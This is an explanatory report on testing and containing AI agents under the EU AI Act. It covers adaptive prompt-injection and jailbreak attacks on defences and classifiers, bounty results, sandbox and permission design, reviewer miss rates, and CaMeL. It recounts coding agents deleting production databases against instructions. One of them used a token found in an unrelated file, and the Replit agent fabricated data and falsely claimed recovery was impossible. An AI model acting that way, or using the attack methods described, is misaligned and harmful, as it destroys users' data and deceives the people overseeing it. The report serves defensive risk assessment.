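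The evidence on how fast attackers learn is mixed. In the second Gray Swan competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants as a group did not become much more efficient. But the figures combine beginners with experts. For several models, successes also came faster for a while, in some cases when a participant found a template that worked widely. An attacker who studies one defence has even more information to learn from.

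Learning also makes a zero-failure test less reassuring, because the test's upper bound on the failure rate applies only to attacks like those tested. A provider that tested Opus 4.5 only with the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL would have recorded no successful attacks, although other attacks on Opus 4.5 worked.

If testers produce 300 doctored CVs by changing the names and job titles in ten templates, the attacks are not independent and may provide little more evidence than ten attempts. With no successes in ten attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 26%. The narrow margins of error in large competitions need the same caution. Dziemian and colleagues give the success rate against tool-using agents as 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because there were many attempts, but it barely reflects how few people may have produced the successes.

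### What a threshold can mean

Article 9(8) requires the provider to set probabilistic thresholds before testing. A useful threshold would state who attacks, what they know, how long they have and what counts as success. Without these details, the provider could meet a threshold such as "an attack success rate below 1%" by choosing weak attacks.

A provider could count attackers instead of attempts. The recruitment agent's provider might require that no more than 5% of expert testers, each with two working days and full knowledge of the CV filter, can make the agent open another applicant's file. Each tester's whole effort counts as one trial, so testers can learn as they go. If they don't share notes, the simple formula becomes reasonable again. The provider would need 59 testers, all of whom fail, to support the claim with 95% confidence. This would take 118 days of skilled work, which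 a large company could afford and a small one probably could not. The result would apply only to attackers with similar skill and time.

A smaller provider could use a cheaper test, such as running the same 500 attacks on every new version and stopping the release if the success rate rises above a set limit. This can show that an update has made the agent more vulnerable, but not that the risk is acceptable.

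The right limit depends on how often people attack and what they gain. If the agent handles 200,000 applications a year and 1% contain hidden instructions, it receives 2,000 attacks a year. If 0.5% of those succeed, there are ten successful attacks. That may be tolerable if each one leads to an undeserved interview and recruiters read the shortlisted CVs, but it would not be if each one leaked the entire applicant database.

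To prevent the leak, the provider should rely on restricting which files the agent can open, not on the model's success rate. The probabilistic threshold is more useful for the ranking, because restricting file access doesn't protect it. The provider could have testers add hidden instructions to the CVs of unqualified applicants, and set a limit in advance on how many of these applicants may reach the shortlist.

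## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

A provider that adds a defence against prompt injection or jailbreaks also has to test it. Developers usually do this with a fixed list of known attacks, which can make a weak defence look strong. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 well-known defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

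### Twelve defences under adapted attacks

The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, and one of the defences, Model Armor, is a Google product. The 12 defences fall into four types:

| Type | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra text in the prompt reminds the model of its real task or tells it to refuse harmful requests. | 95% or more against Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO |
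| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks. | 96% against MetaSecAlign, 100% against StruQ and Circuit Breakers |
| Filtering | A separate model screens text for attacks. | At least 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% against PIGuard |
| Secret knowledge | The system runs a hidden check that an attack should disturb. | 76% to 95% against MELON; attackers also bypassed Data Sentinel in every case |

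The rates come from different tests and models, so they do not rank the defences.

Every attack used the same loop of proposing an input, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and improving them. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal values to calculate which changes to the text would help. They usually need access to the model itself, and the researchers consider them unreliable.
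- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks and rewards it for getting closer to the goal.
- Search methods have a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, here up to 800 times.
- Human attackers rely on their own ideas. More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Human attackers did best as a group. In the 29 scenarios attacked by both people and the automated search, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

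These rates do not predict how often real attackers will succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers ample computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. When they attacked filters, their search also had access to the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a job applicant submitting a doctored CV would not have.

### Why a fixed list overstates a defence

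Suppose the recruitment agent's provider buys a filter that blocks 990 of 1,000 known prompt injections. The 1% failure rate applies only to that list. An attacker who meets the filter will abandon the wordings it blocks and either reuse one of the ten that work or write a new one. From then on, nearly every attack may succeed, even though the filter would still block 99% of the original list.

The developers may also have trained the filter on the same list or on similar attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI also used. The adapted search succeeded 96% of the time on tasks from the same benchmark.

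A fixed list of attacks can even fail to show whether a defence does anything. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A vendor could therefore have added any of the seven defences that Nasr and colleagues tried on this model and truthfully reported an attack success rate of 0%. The adapted search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one. Spotlighting, at 47%, seems to have helped, while PromptGuard made no difference.

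Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini more often too, though they did not test this. Their results support the claim that none of the 12 defences is reliable against a determined attacker, but not the stronger claim that all 12 are worthless.

### Anthropic's filters and the people who attacked them

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have a narrower purpose than most of these defences. They are meant to stop people from using the company's Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*.

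A classifier here is a language model trained to score text as harmful or harmless. Its developers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted topics, such as school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. Another model uses the list to write thousands of training examples, and the developers add translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. One classifier checks what the user writes, and a second scores Claude's answer word by word and can stop it midway.

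Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions, even when an answer counted if it had only half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it would hardly have been practical as a commercial product.

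With an improved version of the filters, Claude refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic and needed 23.7% more computing than without them. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. These attacks were again prepared in advance, although some were designed to get around classifiers.

In February 2025, Anthropic let people try to get past its defences in a demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

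Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and closed gaps.

Willison objected that the original bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, although a method that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed a concerning gap. Whether a partial jailbreak should count depends on the harm. Making a weapon takes many steps, and Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer for 60% of them, as their best participant did. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, since real steps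 are not independent and attackers can retry, but it shows why Anthropic cared most about universal jailbreaks. For the recruitment agent, a partial jailbreak has to count because a single answer that discloses an applicant's health record is already harmful.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the first version. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or have Claude answer in code words that a filter checking only the answer could not interpret. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a filter that checks the answer together with the question. To save compute, a very lightweight check of Claude's internal activity screens all traffic first and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

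The new system adds roughly 1% to computing costs, according to Anthropic, and refused 0.05% of real traffic in a one-month trial. Testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts.

The cost savings are well supported, but the other two improvements are less certain. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of only 0.073% for a first-generation system. From that baseline, the drop to 0.05% is about a third.

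Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in about 695,000 on the first-generation system. If the new system were no better, testers would find 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and would have a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats the attempts as independent and equally skilled, which they were not. The count alone is weak evidence that the new filter is stronger, though it probably is, since it addresses two known weaknesses.

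The results of adversarial testing can depend heavily on who does it. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How long an expert needs

If experts can break every defence, it is more useful to measure how much work that takes. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, but that of two models released six months apart, the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, puts the times at ten minutes for the earlier model and seven hours for the later one.

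The hours testers need to get past a model's safeguards apply only to the kind of request they tried. Davies reports that, on one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have invested heavily in protection against biological weapons, and investment seems to affect how long safeguards hold much more than a model's capability does. If a model resists questions about pathogens for five hours, a recruitment provider should therefore not assume that it will also resist a recruiter who asks it to guess an applicant's religion.

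The institute's latest published figure appears to be from spring 2026. The technology site The Decoder reports that the institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request they tried. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for the newest ChatGPT model and probably describes the same test. The models and requests differed from those behind the earlier seven-hour figure, so the slightly shorter time does not mean that safeguards got worse.

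Expert hours may become a poorer measure of how hard a defence is to break as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures attacks in dollars, which cover both labour and computing. FAR.AI attacked four models under identical conditions in July 2026. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that would cost an attacker less than about $14,000.

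OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement on those tests, but a buyer cannot tell from it how many hours or dollars a new jailbreak would take.

### Is a breakable filter worth having?

This evidence could mean that filters reduce risk whenever they make attacks harder, or that they add little because somebody eventually breaks them. The first reading fits the AI Act's definition of risk better, since fewer people attempt a harder attack and its probability falls. Even Nasr and colleagues call filters useful, though limited, because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

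The right reading for a system depends on what attackers stand to gain. An attack is worth developing if the gain per use, multiplied by the number of uses before the provider stops it, exceeds the cost of finding it.

The second reading mostly fits a CV-screening system that can only score applicants. An undeserved interview is rarely worth $14,000 or a day of expert work. But if someone sells the successful wording to 2,000 applicants, each needs to pay only $7 to cover the $14,000. The filter then protects the ranking only if the provider notices the pattern and blocks it quickly. The same applies to software that scores exams, since students share what works.

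A credit-scoring system is in a worse position because a fraudster who invests $14,000 in an attack can recover it by taking out a single $20,000 loan and disappearing. Raising the cost of an attack still deters some fraudsters, but the lender also needs checks that do not depend on the model, such as confirming the borrower's income with the employer.

The first reading fits systems in which one success is catastrophic and the attacker has a large budget. An agent that can operate part of an electricity grid may attract a hostile state, which could easily spend seven hours or $14,000 on an attack. An agent that can export every applicant's file has a similar problem on a smaller scale. In both cases the provider should remove the dangerous permission. It may keep a filter as an extra layer, but should give it little or no credit when estimating the residual risk.

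Harms that require many successful steps again support the second reading. OpenAI argues that severe misuse in biology and cybersecurity requires a chain of steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. This works if an attacker who passes one barrier still faces the next, but a universal jailbreak may bypass them all.

A filter can also harm people who are not attacking anything. If the recruitment agent handles 200,000 applications a year, a wrongful refusal rate of 0.38% affects 760 applicants, and a rate of 0.05% affects 100. Anthropic measured these rates on chat traffic, so a CV filter could do better or worse. A security engineer whose CV describes work on prompt injection might well be wrongly refused. The provider can limit the harm by sending flagged CVs to a recruiter instead of rejecting them. Some filters also make an agent much less useful. With PIGuard,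 Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

### What a red-team report has to state

A report that testers could not break a system means little unless it gives the conditions of the test. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has headings for several of these conditions, but a provider can record all of them now. The entries below are invented examples for the recruitment agent.

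| What to state | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker knowledge | Testers had read the CV filter's code and saw its scores. | Full knowledge of MELON raised the search's success rate from 76% to 95%. |
| Effort | Six experienced testers worked 16 hours each. | Experts broke a version of Anthropic's filters that had withstood universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme. |
| Budget | $5,000 for computing and at most 20,000 model calls | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, half the search's successes took 13 or more attempts. |
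| Stopping rule | Testing ends after 96 hours of work, whether or not anyone succeeds. | Anthropic's demonstration would have had no winner if it had ended after five days. |
| System version | Model, prompt, filter, filter settings and tool permissions on the test date | Anthropic's prototype withstood the bounty with settings that refused 44% of traffic. |
| Retests | Results before and after each fix, with dates | A fix may fail, or close only the one route that testers reported. |

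The report also has to define a successful attack and state who or what judged it. Automatic judges make mistakes that attackers can exploit. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. A person should therefore check the successes and a sample of the failures.

Testers should attack the finished product, not just its filter. During Anthropic's bounty programme, one report appeared to describe a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Testing the filter alone would not have revealed this error.

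After a fix, the provider should first repeat the old attacks to check whether the fix stops them and whether an update has reopened an earlier gap. Testers then need time to look for ways around the fix. OpenAI did both for GPT-6 Astra, repeating jailbreaks from earlier test periods and running new rounds of automated attacks. The provider should also measure wrongful refusals again, because the easiest way to block an attack is to make the filter stricter for everyone.

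Sometimes there is no time for a full retest before release. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the AI Security Institute broke them, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The hazard register should then keep the attack success rate from before the fix and list the fix as untested.

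## Coding agents: a deleted database and the sandboxes that contain such errors

An agent can do serious damage even when nobody is attacking it. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, which held the application's live data, after the customer had told it to stop making changes. A similar, better documented case followed in April 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues, coding agents are usually subject only to transparency duties under the AI Act. But the recruitment agent also works on databases through tools, so its provider faces the same hazard.

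### A deletion during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days using Replit's agent to build a web front end for a database of business contacts. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all code changes and told the agent to show every proposed change before making it. The agent deleted the database anyway. Dhaka Stream reports that it held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

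Lemkin says the agent then fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible. That claim was wrong. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, and The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback function that also reverses database changes. A customer who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

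The agent deleted data in the production database, so it must have had write access there. The freeze was an instruction to the model, and evidently no other software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* lists separate databases and safer rollback among the fixes that followed. The separation seems more important, because an agent that can reach only a development database cannot delete the live one, even if it ignores its instructions.

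### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published an account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab published one for the company's hosting provider, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

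The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. To do this, it used an API token, a secret string that identifies a program to an online service, which it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent sent one request, and Railway's software immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

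The backups seemed to be gone too, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

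Crane, writing before the recovery, complained that customers could not limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, for example for a single project, but admitted that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Crane's complaint about operations still partly holds, because the narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list, apart from a type meant for outside apps, restrict where a program can act but not what it can do there. A token for the production project alone might therefore have allowed the same deletion.

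Railway has since changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, as its website already did, and customers can undo a deletion during that time. The delay protects them equally well whether an agent, a script or an engineer made the mistake.

Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, a list of the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. The list is good evidence that the agent's instructions contained these rules, since Crane says they match Cursor's documented prompt and PocketOS's own project rules. It is weaker evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote the explanation afterwards, when asked for one. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" has the same weakness. A provider investigating such an incident should start from the log of tool calls.

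Two later cases are less well documented. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, as Antipov reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026). In the other, an agent rebuilding a test environment followed links into live folders and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. In all three cases from 2026, the agent apparently confused test resources with live ones. The recruitment agent's provider could list this confusion in its hazard register.

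### Deny-by-default and least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for computers that several people share. Three of these principles apply directly to agents.

"Fail-safe defaults" means that a system refuses every access unless someone has granted it, which engineers now call deny-by-default. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that mistakes are easier to catch under this rule. If an administrator forgets to permit something useful, a user soon complains and the administrator corrects it, but a failure to forbid something dangerous can go unnoticed until somebody does it. A list of forbidden commands has this weakness, since it might block the usual command for deleting files but miss a short program that does the same.

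Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user has only the rights that the job requires. This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. PocketOS's token violated the principle badly, since managing web domains does not require the right to delete a database.

"Complete mediation" means that the system checks every access to every object, whatever the route. Railway's API checked the agent's token, but the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions through the website, so the agent could avoid it by using the API.

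An instruction such as "do not delete files" meets none of these principles because it is only text in the model's prompt. The model may overlook it, misread it or follow a hidden instruction instead. Nannini and colleagues therefore count "privilege minimization outside the generative model" among the cybersecurity challenges specific to agents. The restriction must be set where the model cannot change it, for instance in the database's permissions. Crane reaches the same conclusion from experience and calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

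Instructions are still worth giving, because they probably make harmful actions rarer. But a provider should not list an instruction in the hazard register as the control that prevents a deletion. For the recruitment agent, the control could be a database account that can read CVs and add scores but cannot delete anything. An engineer can test it by sending a deletion request from that account. When an applicant asks the employer to erase their data, a separate program can delete it after a staff member confirms the request.

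### What a current sandbox restricts

A coding agent is harder to restrict than a recruitment agent because its job is to write and run new programs. Developers therefore put it in a sandbox. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on each shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) and on every program it starts, so the limits hold even if a permitted command does more than its name suggests.

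A sandboxed command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Some files in the project folder remain protected, including Claude Code's own settings, because editing them could give the command more rights. By default, a command can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords and tokens, so it could have read a token like the one at PocketOS.

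**Network.** The command has no direct connection to the internet. Its requests go through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which checks each destination's name against a list of permitted ones. The list starts empty, and the user can approve additions. The proxy would have stopped the request at PocketOS unless someone had already permitted Railway's address, which is quite likely at a company that manages its servers there. The proxy does not normally inspect encrypted traffic, so a program can sometimes use a permitted destination to reach a forbidden one.

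**Credentials.** The user can hide chosen files and variables from sandboxed commands or, in some cases, "mask" them. A command then receives only a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real token into requests to approved destinations. The agent can still use a masked token but cannot leak it, because it never has the real value. Masking the Railway token would not have prevented the database's deletion if the proxy had been set to insert the token into requests to Railway. The account's owner therefore also has to limit what the token can do.

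Claude Code's permission rules can allow a tool to run without approval, ask for confirmation, or deny its use. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A broad deny rule therefore overrides a more specific allow rule. Deny rules apply even in the mode that skips approval prompts. But rules for shell commands match only the text of the command. If a rule allows the command that runs a project's tests, the agent can put any code into a test and run it, and only the sandbox limits what that code can do.

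OpenAI's Codex works in a similar way, and by default its commands have no network access. OpenAI (2026) describes the settings for its own staff, who cannot override the administrators' requirements. The company keeps Codex's login credentials in the operating system's secure store, allows some commands that only display information, and requires approval for unfamiliar websites. It also logs prompts, approval decisions, tool results and requests blocked by the proxy. Such logs could help a provider with post-market monitoring, since they record what a user asked for as well as what the agent did.

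Several of Claude Code's defaults are not fail-safe. The sandbox is off until someone turns it on. If it cannot start, for example because a component is missing, commands run without it. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox, usually after a person or an automatic reviewer approves. These defaults make the product easier to use, but a company that relies on the sandbox as a safety measure has to change them.

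### An example policy

The policy below is for a team using Claude Code to develop the recruitment agent's software. It goes in the project's settings file, and its two network destinations are invented.

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm run test *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": ["Read(./.env)", "Read(./secrets/**)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
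    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "autoAllowBashIfSandboxed": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["packages.example", "git.example"]
    }
  }
}
```

The agent may run the project's tests without approval, but a person must confirm before it uploads code. It may not read the files where developers commonly keep passwords. Claude Code will not start without the sandbox, and the agent cannot retry a blocked command outside it. Sandboxed commands can read only the project within the user's home folder.

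The applicant database is not on the list of allowed network destinations, so a sandboxed command cannot reach it by default. A developer could still approve a new destination when Claude Code prompts for approval. An administrator can remove that option, but only in settings that take precedence over the project's settings file.

The policy leaves one large gap because the sandbox covers only shell commands. Connectors that run on the developer's machine and link to outside services have the developer's full access. If someone installs a connector for the applicant database, the agent can use it regardless of the network list. The team would need a deny rule for that connector or, better, a database account that cannot delete anything. It could also run all of Claude Code in a virtual machine, which would put the connectors inside the boundary too.

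### How well people and software review actions

An ask rule works only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment and had no data of their own to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own projects. But low stakes alone would hardly explain the decline within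 a session, which fits what engineers call approval fatigue.

Sandboxes make most permission prompts unnecessary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut them by 84% in the company's internal use. At OpenAI, about 93% of Codex's actions in a typical sample stay inside the sandbox, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

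Both companies now let a second AI model review the remaining actions, a feature Anthropic calls "auto mode" and OpenAI calls "Auto-review". OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. In the sample from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review and would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

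The reviewers miss some dangerous actions:

| Test | Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 dangerous commands in the coding study | Paid testers | 86.4% |
| The same commands | Anthropic's auto mode | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | An earlier version of auto mode | 17% |
| Synthetic attacks, after improvements to the reviewer | Anthropic's auto mode | 7% |
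| Synthetic cases of agents exceeding their instructions | OpenAI's Auto-review | 9.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to accidents like the one at PocketOS because the actions came from real work. But it is based on only nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's history.

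Auto mode wrongly refused 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it returns decisions to the user, which is a simple fallback mode.

Anthropic concludes that automatic review is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Its data support this for routine coding, although the company has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. Having a person also check every command in the experiment would have raised the number caught from 937 to only 943 of the 1,053, because the testers refused just six commands that auto mode allowed. The data don't show that automatic review beats a careful expert, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, because testers misled it.

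A provider of a high-risk system cannot replace people with a model, because Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight. But it can ask people to make fewer, more meaningful decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. A recruiter would probably pay more attention to a proposed shortlist with reasons than to 40 separate requests to open a file or send an email. The provider could also copy Anthropic's method and occasionally insert a harmless test request that the recruiter ought to refuse. The share of test requests that recruiters refuse would be much better evidence of oversight than a record of clicks on "approve".

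### Flaws in the sandboxes themselves

Sandboxes have flaws of their own, and Anthropic has fixed two in Claude Code that might have let an outsider influence what the sandbox allowed. Until a recent version, the settings file in a downloaded project could override a user's decision to forbid commands outside the sandbox. The user's decision now takes precedence. The proxy also used to connect to whatever address a permitted domain name resolved to, even a private service on the user's own machine. It now refuses most such connections unless the user has allowed the address.

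Users also create gaps by approving commands too broadly. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command that begins with "python". This rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such rules while it is active, so the commands still go to the reviewing model.

A provider that relies on a sandbox should therefore record the sandbox's version and settings in the risk management file and test its limits after each update. For a simple test, an engineer can have the agent run one command that writes outside the project folder and another that contacts a forbidden address, and confirm that both fail. This checks the limits actually in force, which may differ from those in the settings file if, for example, the sandbox failed to start.

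### When the permitted tool does the damage

Even a flawless sandbox cannot prevent an agent from misusing the access it has been given. As Anthropic points out, an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and one that can write to the project folder can damage the code there. If the sandbox allows access to a public code-sharing site, the agent can publish confidential files on it. Data-flow controls such as CaMeL are designed to prevent such leaks.

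Some misuse involves no forbidden data or destination. The recruitment agent needs to write to the applicant whose file is open, and the email software can block messages to everyone else. But if the agent misreads a qualified nurse's CV and sends a rejection, it has still used the right tool, file and address.

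## CaMeL: permissions that follow the data

If a sandbox lets the recruitment agent email applicants, the agent can send an applicant their own interview time or another applicant's health record. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), attaches permissions to the data instead.

CaMeL limits what can happen after a model reads malicious text, rather than relying on a model to recognise it. It is built on the assumption that any model that reads a doctored CV may obey it, because models cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

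### One request, step by step

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with an example in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document Bob requested at their last meeting. Bob's email address and the document's title are in the meeting notes. Suppose an attacker has edited the notes to replace Bob's address with another one and add an instruction to forward the payroll file.

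CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools. It fetches the notes and tags them with their source and with the people who may read them.
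3. When the program needs a fact from the notes, the interpreter passes them to a separate reading model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter gives each returned value the tags of the data it came from. The address therefore counts as untrusted, like the notes.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or refuses the call. A policy is a small function that somebody has written in advance.

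In simplified form, the program might look like this:

```python
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
title = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = find_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The instruction to also forward the payroll file has no effect. The reading model may follow it, but that model has no tools, and the program has no line that sends a second file.

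The altered address is more dangerous because the program sends the document to whatever address the reading model returns. Willison's earlier design, the "dual LLM pattern" of 2023, separated the two models but did not track where values came from, so it would have sent the document to the attacker. CaMeL's email policy detects that the address came from the notes and is not a known contact, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user to approve it.

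For the recruitment agent, the provider could write a policy that an email to an applicant may contain only approved template text and data from that applicant's own file. The interpreter would then block an email containing another applicant's health record, even if the address was permitted. The design also improves privacy, because the planning model's supplier never receives the CVs and a smaller reading model could run on the provider's own computers.

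### Tasks completed, attacks stopped and the cost

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 security tests and 97 ordinary tasks covering office work, messaging, banking and travel. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the published results. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and stopped every attack it was designed to stop. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

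*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains why AgentDojo still counted two attacks as successful. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark wrongly counted this as obeying the attacker.

Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with the policies off and then on. They tried each task three times without an attack and with nine different attacks. The table counts only the attacked runs that finished.

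| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
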